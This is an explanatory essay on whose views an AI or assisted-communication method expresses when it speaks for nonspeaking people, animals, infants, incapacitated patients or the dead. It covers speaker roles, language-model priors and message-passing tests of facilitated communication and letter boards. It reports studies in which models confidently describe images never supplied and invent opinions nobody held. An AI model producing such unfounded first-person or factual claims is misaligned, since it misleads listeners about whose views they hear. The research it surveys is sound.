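# How to tell whose views an AI expresses when it speaks for animals, nonverbal patients, infants or the dead

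## Who may be the author when an AI speaks for someone

AI systems now produce statements in the name of people and animals who have little or no means of confirming them. Some write sentences from the signals of people who do not speak. Others assign meanings to animal calls and infants' cries, estimate which treatment an unconscious patient would choose, or write messages in the style of someone who has died. The listener gets first-person statements whose content may come from the being the AI speaks for (the represented being), from someone else, or from the software alone.

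Four different systems could produce the sentence "I want to stay here". A phone app displays it when a dog whines at the front door. A speech device plays it for a nonspeaking woman whose family is thinking of moving her to another care home. A cry analyser prints it under a video of an infant on a parent's chest. A daughter asks a chatbot she built from her dead father's emails whether to move his ashes, and it writes the sentence in reply.

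Different facts would make the sentence true in each case. The dog must prefer staying to going out, and the whine must come from that preference, though the dog need not have a thought resembling an English sentence. The woman must mean the care home and not, say, the room she is sitting in, and she must have chosen the message or at least its meaning. For the infant, "want" can hardly mean more than comfort in this position and distress on leaving it. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship*, note that even older children who are learning language through a communication aid may not yet know what they want to say on matters of opinion. The father no longer has wishes, so the sentence can only report what he wanted while alive or guess at what he would have said if asked. If he never thought about his ashes, he had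 no such wish, but it may still be true that he would have answered this way.

### Five possible authors

The sociologist Erving Goffman thought the word "speaker" was too coarse, so he divided it into separate roles. As *Footing* (Gill, 2023) summarizes them, the animator is the person speaking, the author selected the words, and the principal is the one whose beliefs or sentiments the words express. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) illustrates the roles with a press secretary who reads out what a speechwriter wrote for a head of state. It defines the principal a little differently, as the party socially responsible for what the press secretary says. The beliefs and the responsibility usually belong to the same person when that person is a head of state, but often don't when an AI is involved.

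The AI is plainly the animator. The author, the one whose knowledge and intentions determine what a message says, is harder to identify, and there are five candidates.

The author may be the being the AI represents, as everybody hopes. It may also be the operator, meaning the person who sets up, prompts or physically assists the system, such as a parent, carer, researcher or mourner. Griffiths and colleagues showed how easily an operator's beliefs can get into what the AI says. They typed a short profile into ChatGPT (female, lives in Mansfield, likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City) and asked it to speak for that person. It produced cheerful first-person remarks about superheroes and football. The remarks would read the same whether the profile recorded the woman's real tastes or a carer's assumptions about her.

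A third possible author is whoever labelled the data. *What are animals saying?* (Peele, 2024) describes how Suresh Neethirajan, who studies farm animals at Dalhousie University, labels recordings by their context. A recording counts as positive if the animal was receiving food and negative if it was hearing a startling noise. If software trained on such recordings later reports that a hen is content, the report partly reflects a human decision about what feeding time means to hens.

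Developers decide what a system can produce. A cry analyser built with five categories can only return one of those five. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who types on a phone in place of speaking, trained a language model on seven months of his own messages. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's filter first removed 269 of the 19,764 messages as potentially offensive. Weinberg did not want software to swear on his behalf. He was both a developer of the system and the person it spoke for, so he had the right to make that edit. Most people who depend on such a system have no say in what its developers leave out.

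The last possible author is the language model itself. Griffiths and colleagues also let ChatGPT answer a conversation partner with no user involved. When told that it was raining, ChatGPT replied that rain can be cozy but also a bit gloomy. Nobody held that opinion. The content of the reply came from the model's training rather than from anyone in the room, whether or not a language model has intentions.

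### How a language model writes when it has received nothing

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or, more precisely, word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model by showing it the beginnings of texts and adjusting its internal numbers until it continues them well. Weinberg's team split "hello, how are you?" into three training examples. Given "hello," the model should continue "how are you?"; given "hello, how" it should continue "are you?"; given "hello, how are" it should supply "you?". Developers train a general-purpose model in much the same way on vast amounts of text, almost none of which came from the person it may later speak for.

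Write *x* for the text around a message, such as the question and the operator's instructions, and *s* for the signal from the represented being. The probability of a message with words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is then

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *x*, *s*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*, *s*) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁, *x*, *s*) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁, *x*, *s*).

If *s* carries nothing that the model can use, it drops out of every term. What remains, P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *x*), is the language-model prior, which describes the text the model would produce without the signal. Suppose the question is "Do you want to stay or move?" and the prior gives "stay" a probability of 0.7, "move" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. With a dead sensor, the device still outputs "stay" seven times in ten. The probabilities must add up to one, so some word always comes out, and "no signal received" appears only if training or a separate check has made that answer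 likely. The output is still grammatical because the model learned grammar from its training text. *Let's Look Before We Leap* (Zisk and Niemeijer, 2025) says that large language models produce something that "statistically looks like a response", and distinguishes this from matching what a user intends.

AI models can give confident answers about images they have not seen. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models about images without supplying them. Across 20 categories of question, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. Scoring answers may not catch this problem, because four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks with no images. The team also trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions. Using clues in the wording, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on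 average on new questions from the same set. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence 57.3–75.0% of the time.

Those percentages come from questions about images and are not error rates for a speech device or a dog app. The mechanism carries over, though, because a model can also answer without using a whine or a brain recording. Training can reduce the fault. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cut the rate of such answers from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% across ten base models, although it also led to some refusals when the image was perfectly good. Answers to blank images disappeared. The remaining errors came from wrong images of the right kind, which suggests that a missing signal may be easier to guard against than a plausible signal from the wrong source.

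### Relaying, predicting and advocating

An AI can speak for someone in three ways, and the wording of the output seldom reveals which.

An AI relays when it decodes a present signal. When the dog app relays, something in the dog's current whine distinguishes wanting to stay from wanting to go out. A test of relaying has to involve that signal, and the app's words should change when the signal does. A model can process a signal well without decoding it. Peele reports that a model from the group that became Project CETI, which hopes to translate sperm whale clicks, could predict the next click with about 99% accuracy, while the researchers still did not know what any of the clicks meant.

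Predicting means inferring a view from past records. The dog app might use logs of 200 earlier departures to predict that this dog will resist the lead after dark. A patient preference predictor infers an incapacitated patient's choice from data about similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposes a version that would use the patient's own earlier decisions. A griefbot, a chatbot built to speak as or about a particular dead person, also predicts. The appropriate check is to compare the predictions with real answers from the same individual that the system was never given.

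An AI that argues for a being's interests from general knowledge is advocating. It might know only that a dog is fourteen and arthritic and that old dogs cope badly with upheaval. The relevant evidence is about interests, such as Neethirajan's finding that chickens make fewer distress noises when farmers clean their housing more often. An advocate can be right even when the animal disagrees, since a frightened dog may want to stay in a burning house. Advocacy in the first person is therefore misleading, because "I want to stay here" sounds like the dog's testimony when the AI is actually making a claim that a vet can dispute, that she would be better off staying.

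Systems shift between these modes without notice. A speech device relays what the user is saying while its signal is strong. When the signal fades and a language model fills the gaps from the user's old messages, the device uses the same voice to predict what the user would say.

### Authorship, fidelity and authority

Knowing who the author is does not establish fidelity or authority. Fidelity is how closely the output matches what the represented being thinks, thought or would have said. Authority is the right to make the system speak in that being's name.

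In the first version of the care home case, the woman does want to stay and has asked a support worker to run her device. The worker, who knows her well, types the gist into the prompt without consulting her, and the device says "I want to stay here". The statement is accurate and the worker had her permission to operate the device, but the worker is the author, not the woman.

Suppose a woman in a care home chooses every word herself, on a device she controls, while the home's manager stands beside her. She would rather leave but is afraid to say so, so she says she wants to stay. She is the author and has every right to speak, so any test of authorship would find nothing wrong, even though the sentence misstates what she thinks.

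In the last version, she writes the sentence privately to her sister, and means it. Staff find it in the device's log and play it on the device at a meeting about her placement. The words are hers and accurate, but she never agreed to say them at the meeting.

When an AI speaks for a dead person, it can be hard to say who the author is. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made of his late father, Fred, which answers only with exact quotations from letters and other material Fred left. Every word is Fred's, but the software matches old passages to new questions, so it could present a line about a pleasant holiday as an instruction about a grave. Morris and Brubaker treat authority separately from the quality of the imitation. They distinguish "ghosts" that people create of themselves from those that others create, and divide the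 second group by whether the dead person authorised them, for example in a will.

### The missing "that is not what I meant"

In ordinary conversation, a speaker can easily correct a misunderstanding that the listener's reply reveals. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives an example from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer, Annie, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. When he starts pointing them out, she realises that he has misunderstood and says that she means the roads, not the shelters. Schegloff calls her correction the last systematic opportunity to catch a misunderstanding of this sort.

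Listeners also ask for clarification, with a "Huh?" or a "Who?". In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted 2,053 such requests in 48.5 hours of informal talk in 12 languages, or one about every 1.4 minutes. Even people chatting in a shared language need clarification this often. Dingemanse and colleagues write that other animals appear to have few if any ways to repair communication problems.

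The dead father cannot object. An infant can cry harder and a dog can refuse to move, and these reactions are real evidence, but neither the infant nor the dog can pick out the word that was wrong. If the woman in the care home can object only through the same device and the same helper, whoever wrote the sentence may also write the correction, or write "yes, that's right". A language model can produce either without any input from her. Her objection protects her only if it can reach the listener by a route that the operator and the software do not control, such as a reliable head shake.

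### People who plainly write their own messages

None of this is a reason to doubt everyone who speaks through a machine. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the tools and methods that supplement or replace speech. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's guide *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)* lists manual signs and gestures, picture and letter boards, and devices that generate speech. It cites an estimate that about 97 million people worldwide might benefit from AAC.

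Many AAC users author their own messages, so there is no question about whose views they express. Zisk (2025), in *AAC users deserve more than crumbs*, gave a conference keynote through communication apps. ISAAC (2025), the field's international society, announced a journal issue in which every paper was written or co-written by an AAC user. Zisk and Niemeijer point out that AAC users already meet people who assume that someone else supplies their words. Requiring each AAC user to pass a test before anyone listens would make that worse.

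Using a language model does not by itself change who the author is. Weinberg spent three months with a model that offered to finish his sentences, and he accepted its suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages. He turned down all 130 suggestions that appeared during a stressful couple of hours at an airport. Once he accepted "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he had not intended to say. The phrase became his, as an editor's phrase becomes a writer's, because it was accurate and he read and chose it. Still, a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports similar worries among AAC users and practitioners about blurring a user's voice with a system's output.

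Weinberg can read a suggestion, reject it and type something else. If a user can't do this, or hasn't been shown to, it is reasonable to doubt that the message is their own. This applies when software supplies content the user may not understand, or when messages appear only with a particular helper present. The second happens in facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person supposedly types.

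Which tests can help depends on who is being represented. In a message-passing test, examiners give the being information that the operator lacks and check whether it appears in the message. A noise test replaces the being's signal with random data to see whether the output gets worse. A held-out test compares the system's predictions with real answers it never received. In a playback experiment, researchers play a sound to animals and watch whether they respond as its supposed meaning predicts.

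| Represented being | Usual mode | Tests available | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspeaking person using a device or helper | Relaying | Message-passing test; noise test; the person's own correction through an independent channel | Proof that a message the person did write is sincere |
| Patient who has lost capacity | Predicting | Held-out test against choices made while capable | The patient's considered verdict on today's decision |
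| Infant | Relaying | Comparison with a separately recorded cause, such as a needle prick or a late feed; noise test | Past statements; any correction in words |
| Animal | Relaying or advocating | Playback experiment; noise test; observing which of two options the animal takes | Any correction in words |
| Dead person | Predicting | Held-out test on letters or messages kept back from the system | Any present signal; any objection |

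## Testing whether a message contains what only the person knows

Suppose the woman in the care home types with a support worker steadying her hand, and the screen shows "I want to stay here". The worker knows about the planned move, so the sentence could have come from either of them. If the message had been about a fox that the woman saw from her window while the worker was off duty, the worker could have written it only by luck. A message-passing test deliberately gives the person information that the worker doesn't have, and repeats this until luck is no longer a good explanation. If the equipment includes a language model, the examiners also have to keep the answer out of its prompt.

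Researchers developed the test in response to facilitated communication (FC), and most of what they know about its strengths and weaknesses comes from the long dispute over that technique.

### How FC spread

Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed facilitated communication (FC) in Melbourne in the 1970s. In FC, a helper called a facilitator supports the typist's hand or arm. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University introduced the technique to the United States around 1990. Its supporters believed that many people who did not speak understood language well but could not control their movements well enough to show it.

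Facilitated communication (FC) caught on quickly. Barry Prizant, a speech-language pathologist, recalls in *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2026) that he first came across it in July 1991, when the Autism Society of America asked him to join a conference panel on FC. Baker writes in *Facilitated Communication* that thousands of people took workshops and bought equipment, and that children who couldn't read suddenly seemed to be writing poetry.

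In 1991, Biklen and his colleagues offered evidence that 22 people they had observed in everyday settings were writing their own messages. As Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) recount in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, the team cited typing errors, phonetic spellings and phrases peculiar to each person. They also cited each person's movements and varying need for support, and some messages containing facts that the facilitator was thought not to know. Odd spellings can arise when two people move one finger around a keyboard, so they don't identify the author. Facts unknown to the facilitator would be much better evidence, but in a classroom nobody can be sure what the facilitator has overheard. In the message-passing test, the examiner controls what the facilitator knows.

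### The test, step by step

The examiner recruits a person and her usual helper, and chooses pictures of things the person knows. In each trial the examiner shows the person a picture, and the person types its name with the helper's normal support. The examiner varies what the helper sees from trial to trial. The order of these conditions should be random, and whoever scores the answers should not know which condition produced them.

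| What the helper sees | Answer if the person is the author | Answer if the helper is the author |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture | The picture's name | The picture's name |
| A different picture | The name of the person's picture | The name of the helper's picture |
| No picture | The picture's name | Nonsense or a guess |

Trials in which both people see the same picture cannot reveal who the author is, but they show whether the pair can and will type during the session. If the pair fails these trials too, the examiner learns little from the session. Trials with different pictures are the most informative because each possible author would produce a different word.

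In the unsighted trials, the helper should look away while the examiner shows the picture, then look back at the keyboard. If the helper were blindfolded throughout, a person who needs her hand steadied might miss the keys even if she knew the answer, so a failure would be harder to interpret. Some examiners add trials in which the person answers without help.

### What happened when researchers hid the answer

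Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, ran one of the first American tests of FC, expecting it to vindicate the method. Wheeler and colleagues published the results in 1993. The study's abstract, reprinted in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, lists nine facilitators and 12 participants, who were the most competent FC users in an institutional autism programme. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website run by critics of FC, describes the facilitators as firm believers in the method who let participants get used to the room, kept sessions short and gave breaks. According to the post, they explained the study to the participants and obtained their agreement through FC, but because nobody had yet validated FC, the researchers also sought permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

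Judges unfamiliar with facilitated communication (FC) scored the answers. The post reports that in a total of 180 trials, no participant gave a clearly correct response to the picture on their own card. When the participant and facilitator saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were ones the facilitator had seen. Participants typed a lot, including spontaneous remarks between tasks, so silence or refusal does not explain the result.

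Saloviita and colleagues tested every pupil who used FC in the two schools in a Finnish city that regularly practised it. This addresses the possible criticism that the previous 12 people were unlucky choices. There were 11 pupils, aged 7 to 15, and all had used FC for one to three years. The school's speech therapist, whom the pupils knew, did the testing, mostly in her usual room. Instead of using screens, she had the facilitators close their eyes while she showed the object or picture.

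When facilitators knew the answer, the typed answers were right in 81 of 100 trials. When facilitators did not know the answer or could not see the keyboard, the typed answers were right or partly right in 3 of 190. In 72 trials of the reading task, the pupil and the facilitator received different words. The facilitator's word was typed in 35 of these trials and the pupil's in two. In another task, the therapist showed pupils a sleeping rabbit and gave the facilitators only the word "sleeps". Several pupils' typed answers then described a sleeping girl, and one added that she was in bed and that it was night.

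Two of the pupils could write single words by themselves, and they did worse with help. One girl used FC to type "ollo illoillo oppi" about a picture of a teddy bear eating honey. When she typed alone, she described it correctly. A boy who could write his name with a pen typed "gåujy" when his facilitator had her eyes closed. The therapist also turned the keyboards face down while the facilitators could not see. Two pupils turned theirs back over, and the other seven kept tapping the blank side.

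The study had two weaknesses. Closed eyes are less reliable than a screen, and the people who scored most of the answers knew which condition each one came from. But an independent scorer who did not know the conditions checked 26% of the answers and agreed on 99% of them. Neither weakness could explain a gap of this size, and peeking would have made FC look better.

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues commissioned by ISAAC, the international society for augmentative and alternative communication, counted only experiments that controlled the facilitator's knowledge as evidence of authorship. It excluded interviews and analyses of typed texts as evidence because they assumed that the disabled person had written the words. The review found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". *Systematic review of facilitated communication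 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, screened 134 more papers and kept 18, none of which tested authorship. Three were qualitative studies and 15 were commentaries, of which 14 criticised facilitated communication. This second review therefore added no new failed tests, but it showed that research on authorship had stopped while people kept using the technique.

A few people did appear to pass. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same critics' website, records passes by 2 of 8 people in a 1995 study by Crews and colleagues, 3 of 18 in a 1993 conference paper by Marks and colleagues, and 2 of 7 in a 1994 study by Simon and colleagues. The list marks these passes as doubtful. It is a partisan source and has flaws. Its entry for a 1993 poster reports skills above the level of guessing but scores the result as 0 of 3. Simon's team later retested one of their students.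 He conveyed no messages through FC when the facilitator did not know the answer. With the Picture Exchange Communication System, in which a person hands over picture cards, he was right every time, although the teacher did not know the answer either.

### How a sincere helper can write without knowing it

The O.D. Heck facilitators were devastated by their results, and nothing suggests that they or the Finnish classroom assistants were faking. Psychologists explain such cases by the ideomotor effect, in which thinking of a movement, or expecting it, can cause a person to make a small version of it without feeling that they did. This is also the usual explanation for why the pointer on a Ouija board moves when everyone touching it denies pushing.

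Some experiments tested whether facilitators were physically guiding the typing. *Controlled Studies* describes work by Kezuka (1997), who used a strain gauge to measure the forces between a facilitator and a disabled typist and found that the facilitator was supplying force cues around the target key. Edelson and colleagues (1998) replaced the facilitator with a mechanical hand support. This should have worked if the participants needed only a steady hand, but none of the six could type with it.

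In 1998, Burgess and colleagues tested whether ordinary people would do the same thing. They trained college students in FC and introduced each one to a partner who the student believed could not speak, but who was working for the researchers. Most students produced answers that matched information only they had received, and attributed those answers at least partly to their partner.

Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied the effect in five experiments in 2003, which *Controlled Studies* summarises. They first asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. On easy questions the students were right more often than chance, and they only partly noticed. In a second group, offering money for more random answers or hurrying people made no significant difference. The team then asked volunteers to act as facilitators and sense a partner's muscle movements. The volunteers again answered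 easy questions better than hard ones, and they felt that the partner, who had not heard any of the questions, had contributed a good deal.

Belief made the illusion stronger. Volunteers who had watched a favourable video about FC were more likely to say it worked than those who had watched an unfavourable one. The last experiment compared touching the partner with only trying to empathise. People gave correct answers both ways, but gave more of them with touch. A helper's confidence that the words come from someone else is therefore poor evidence that they do, because people feel it even when they are producing the words themselves.

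People can also influence answers without touching the one who gives them. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, and Hans then got most of them wrong. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly as the tapping began and straightened up when it reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when they straightened. The comparison with assisted communication concerns the questioners, who were intelligent, honest and certain that they had done nothing. Some defenders of assisted communication resent it because it seems to liken autistic people to horses.

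### How many trials a fair test needs

Imagine that examiners test the woman in the care home with a choice of four pictures. They show her one while her support worker looks away, and she then selects a picture on her device with the worker's usual help. If no information gets through, the answer will be right a quarter of the time. The probability of exactly *k* right answers in *n* trials is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(*n* − *k*),

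where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* trials are the right ones. In ten trials, the chance of five or more right answers from guessing alone is 7.8%, and the chance of six or more is 2.0%. Researchers usually accept a result only if guessing would produce it less than 5% of the time, so she needs six.

Now suppose that she does pass information, but is right half the time because she tires or her sight is poor. She would reach six out of ten in only 38% of tests, so more often than not the examiners would record a failure for somebody who can do the task.

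| Trials | Right answers needed | Chance of passing by guessing | Chance of passing if right half the time | Chance of passing if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.0% | 38% | 85% |
| 20 | 9 | 4.1% | 75% | 99% |
| 40 | 16 | 2.6% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Forty trials are a lot for someone who tires easily, but the examiners can spread them over several days. They should fix the number of trials in advance, because the percentages in the table no longer hold if the score affects when they stop.

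They can use the same arithmetic to test whether the worker influenced the answers. Suppose that in 40 trials with different pictures, the woman's picture comes up 5 times and the worker's 26 times. If the worker had no influence and the woman was only guessing, the worker's picture should come up about 10 times, and the chance of it coming up 26 or more times would be below one in a million.

Open questions such as "What is this?" need fewer trials, because a guess is very unlikely to produce the right word, such as "stapler". Someone who could name half the objects would have less than one chance in a million of missing 20 in a row. But a score of zero cannot rule out rare successes, because someone who could name only one object in 20 would still miss all 20 36% of the time.

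The chance of a correct guess also rises quickly if the helper knows which objects are in the examiner's bag. In a 1994 study by Cabay, facilitators knew the pool of items, and 19% of answers were right in trials where they did not know which item was the answer. The only success in the Finnish object-naming test looks like such a guess. The answer was a pocketknife, which the therapist had used twice before, and the same pair had just typed "pocketknife" in response to a ball. Examiners should therefore use new items that the helper has never seen.

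### What a pass and a failure each license

If the woman scores 25 out of 40 while the worker's view is blocked, some of the information in the message is coming from her. Before accepting this result, the examiners should check that the worker could not have seen a reflection or overheard a remark, and repeat the test on another day. If the result holds up, it shows that she understands the task and can contribute through this device with this worker, which would be a strong reason to take her other messages seriously.

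A correct answer would not prove that she wrote all the messages attributed to her. Naming a picture of a kettle takes one word, while a page about her feelings towards her family gives the worker far more room to finish a phrase or choose between two readings of an unclear movement. The examiners could go further by having her watch a short film and describe it to a worker who has not seen it. If the details in the description are right, they came from her, even if the worker tidied the grammar.

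A failure is harder to interpret. If she fails in every condition, even when the worker sees the same picture, something may be wrong with the session, the pictures or her health that day. If she succeeds when the worker sees the same picture but types nonsense when the worker can't see it, the examiners have no evidence that she contributes. If she names a different picture that was shown only to the worker, they have evidence that the worker wrote those answers.

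Even then, they have learned only about messages produced this way, and she may understand everything people say around her. The Finnish girl who typed nonsense with a facilitator could name the same pictures aloud, and Simon's student did perfectly with picture cards. The sensible next step after a failure is to look for another way for her to communicate, since she still needs one.

### Letter boards without touch

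Two newer methods avoid the physical contact that made FC notorious. In the rapid prompting method (RPM), the helper holds up a letter board, talks and prompts, but doesn't touch the person as she points to the letters. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed RPM while teaching her autistic son Tito, who later learned to write and type on his own. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained with Mukhopadhyay, founded Spelling to Communicate (S2C), which now has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

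A New York Times report, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), describes an RPM session in which Mukhopadhyay asked Ally Betchan, a 22-year-old Texan, to make up a story. Betchan spelled "Donna knows" and got stuck. Mukhopadhyay sometimes tapped on her thigh beneath the board or leaned towards a letter, and Betchan eventually added "caring hurts". Nobody watching could tell which of them had chosen those words. Mukhopadhyay told the newspaper that parents, in their enthusiasm, often steer the output, and that only about 15 of the thousands of people she has trained went on to write or type on their own.

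Practitioners say that these methods have nothing to do with facilitated communication (FC) because they involve no touch. But the horse Clever Hans picked up cues from people who weren't touching him, so a lack of touch doesn't rule out cueing, though his case can't show whether cueing happens in any given session. A message-passing test would work the same way when the assistant holds the letter board as when the assistant holds the person's hand. Mukhopadhyay and other practitioners refuse to take part in one because, they say, it puts disabled people under stress to satisfy sceptics.

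The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that one such study was due to appear in the *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* in 2018 but did not. The researchers had planned to recruit several participants but ended up writing a case study of one mother and her minimally verbal son. The mother had told people that she was taking part, so readers could have identified her, and she revoked her consent. According to an abstract still online, the team ran blinded and unblinded tests and found no evidence of authentic communication. The study covers a single case, and outsiders cannot examine its details.

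In July 2026 Schlosser, Shane and colleagues published *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, which looked for adequate tests of authorship. They found 5,856 studies that mentioned Rapid Prompting Method or its variants, but none tested authorship adequately by their criteria. A similar search by Schlosser in 2017 had found 108 studies and no adequate test. The 2026 team recommends that people not use these methods until controlled trials have shown that they work.

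Emily Willingham, a science writer, called the review a polemic in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026). She pointed out that the reviewers had written in advance that they expected to find few studies or none, and that they excluded research based on eye movements or on the language of the messages. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, made a similar complaint, comparing the review to one on whether babies know that hidden objects still exist, limited to the past ten years and a single kind of experiment. Such a review would also find nothing, although decades of other research have answered the question.

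Willingham is right that a review that found no eligible studies differs from a series of failed tests. RPM and S2C have not failed as FC did, because hardly anyone has tested them. But Jaswal's comparison works only if other methods have already established who composes the messages spelled on letter boards, and the main studies that might have done this are his own.

Assisted spelling has spread into public life. In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several of its advocates, including two people who do not speak, to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which helps set federal research priorities. In April *Upward Bound*, a book by Woody Brown, became a New York Times bestseller. Brown is autistic and communicates through a letter board that his mother holds, and readers argued over whether he or his mother had written the book. *MAHA's treatments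 for autism* (Allen, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Bonker, who types on a keyboard held by her mother, wants government agencies to pay for training in assisted spelling. Book sales and committee appointments don't show who wrote the words. Brown could have written every word of his book, and a message-passing test would be a quick way to support that claim.

### The eye-tracking and spelling studies

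In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) set out to study authorship without a message-passing test. Nine nonspeaking autistic people, all with more than two years' experience using letter boards, wore eye-tracking glasses while a familiar assistant read them an article and asked 24 questions. The assistant held the board but did not touch the participants.

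The researchers reasoned that cueing ought to be slow, because for every letter the assistant would have to signal one of 26 options and the speller would have to notice, interpret and act on the signal. Yet the participants took a median of about 0.95 seconds between letters in correctly spelled words, and 94% of the letters they pointed to fitted the words they produced. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second ahead. Like fluent typists, they paused longer between words than within them and were quicker with common pairs of letters.

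These results count strongly against the idea that the nine were holding out a finger while the assistant moved letters under it. They are weaker evidence about who chose the words. An assistant would need to signal only the first few letters of "sunflower" to someone who can spell. A pause before a new word could mean that the speller is planning it or waiting for a cue. Participants also varied widely around the average, and one looked ahead at only 32% of the correct letters. Most importantly, the assistant had read the article and heard the questions, so a correct answer could have come from either person.

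Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* acknowledges that an assistant could influence a speller, but calls the study an "existence proof" that some people can convey their own thoughts with a letter board. The study's design cannot show this, because it would have needed at least some questions whose answers the assistant did not know.

A later study, *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, removed the assistant from the task. Thirty-one nonspeaking autistic people tapped letters as they lit up on a screen, in a game modelled on Whac-A-Mole. Sometimes the letters spelled a sentence the participants had just heard, such as "I should water the backyard today". Anyone who knew the spelling could predict the next letter and tap it sooner. Sixteen of the 31 were faster on these sentences than on meaningless sequences, which suggests that they knew something about spelling.

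This is useful evidence, because sceptics often ask how people could spell if nobody taught them to read. It does not show who wrote a message typed with an assistant, and Jaswal says the study was not meant to authenticate any method. Katharine Beals, a linguist and critic of assisted spelling, proposes simpler checks in *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*. A person could put the label "dog" on a picture of a dog, or read a note offering a video or a trip outside and fetch the tablet. The participants who did well at tapping would be good candidates for a test in which they tap out the name of a picture with no helper.

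### Anxiety, and people who learn to type alone

Supporters object mainly that message passing makes people anxious. Jaswal and colleagues add that children who speak get years of practice at telling adults things the adults don't know, while children who don't speak get very little. Training with a letter board also tends to use material the assistant knows. A person might therefore fail the test because the task is unfamiliar, even if she can write her own messages in ordinary life.

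Both points are plausible and are good reasons to test people gently and let them practise, as many researchers did. The Finnish study took place in familiar speech therapy sessions. Another team, which *Controlled Studies* lists under Vazquez (1995), ran its test as a game over five months, and no participant passed. Beals, quoted by The Transmitter, asks why anxiety would spoil a picture-naming task but not a session wearing eye-tracking headgear. Eberlin and colleagues gave 21 people 20 hours of training with FC in 1993, and none showed unexpected abilities once the facilitator was screened.

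Anxiety also does not explain the pattern of errors. A nervous person might freeze or make mistakes, but she should also do so when the helper has seen the same picture, and anxiety would not enable her to name a picture that only the helper had seen. When Howard Shane, a specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, tested a 16-year-old girl in 1992 for a court case, every object she named correctly was one that her facilitator had seen. Stress might make someone rely more on a helper, but then the words typed under stress are the helper's, which matters a great deal if the person is to be questioned in a court or a hospital.

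Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) make a different argument in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, a commentary published in *Autism Research* in January. They say that failed message-passing tests do not show that assisted methods never lead to independent typing. They know people who now type alone and credit the assistance they once had. They want research into how this happens, though they say that "more message passing studies are not what we have in mind".

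Beals and three other critics replied in May with a letter, *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026), and Jaswal's group answered with *Independent typers exist* (2026). Part of the dispute is about particular typists. Jaswal names Jordyn Zimmerman as someone who types independently. *ASHA 2025*, a critic's account of a conference session, says that Zimmerman never used any form of facilitated communication. The critic also reports never having seen a video of Danny Whitty, another well-known typist, answering an unrehearsed question unaided.

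If people do learn to type alone after years with a letter board, the training may be worth having. Their later success would still not establish who wrote their earlier messages. A child who now rides a bicycle alone may have spent months with a parent steering. A family deciding whether to move a relative to another home needs to know who wrote today's message, and they cannot learn that from even a high success rate for the training.

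David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, commissioned the January commentary as editor of *Autism Research*. He had attended a conference where autistic adults communicated with letter boards and keyboards, and his impression was that there was little or no manipulation, though he called this "only anecdotal". He believes that some autistic people benefit from assisted methods, particularly those who become independent. He also considers message passing "a very reasonable strategy", provided that researchers test enough people to find out for whom the methods work.

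His position fits the evidence best. Critics have overwhelming evidence against FC but very few direct tests of letter boards. Supporters have shown that some nonspeaking people can spell, but not who writes the messages. If a minority of spellers write their own messages, a large study with enough trials could find them. If researchers gave 200 spellers the 40-trial test described above and none could do the task, about five would still pass by guessing. Everyone who passed would therefore need a second round with new pictures, which would remove all the lucky guessers about 87% of the time. A speller who got half the trials right on average would have an 85% chance of passing both rounds. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who thinks the risk of underestimating nonspeaking people deserves more weight, is now running blinded tests of assisted spelling.

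## Changing the inputs to see which one the words follow

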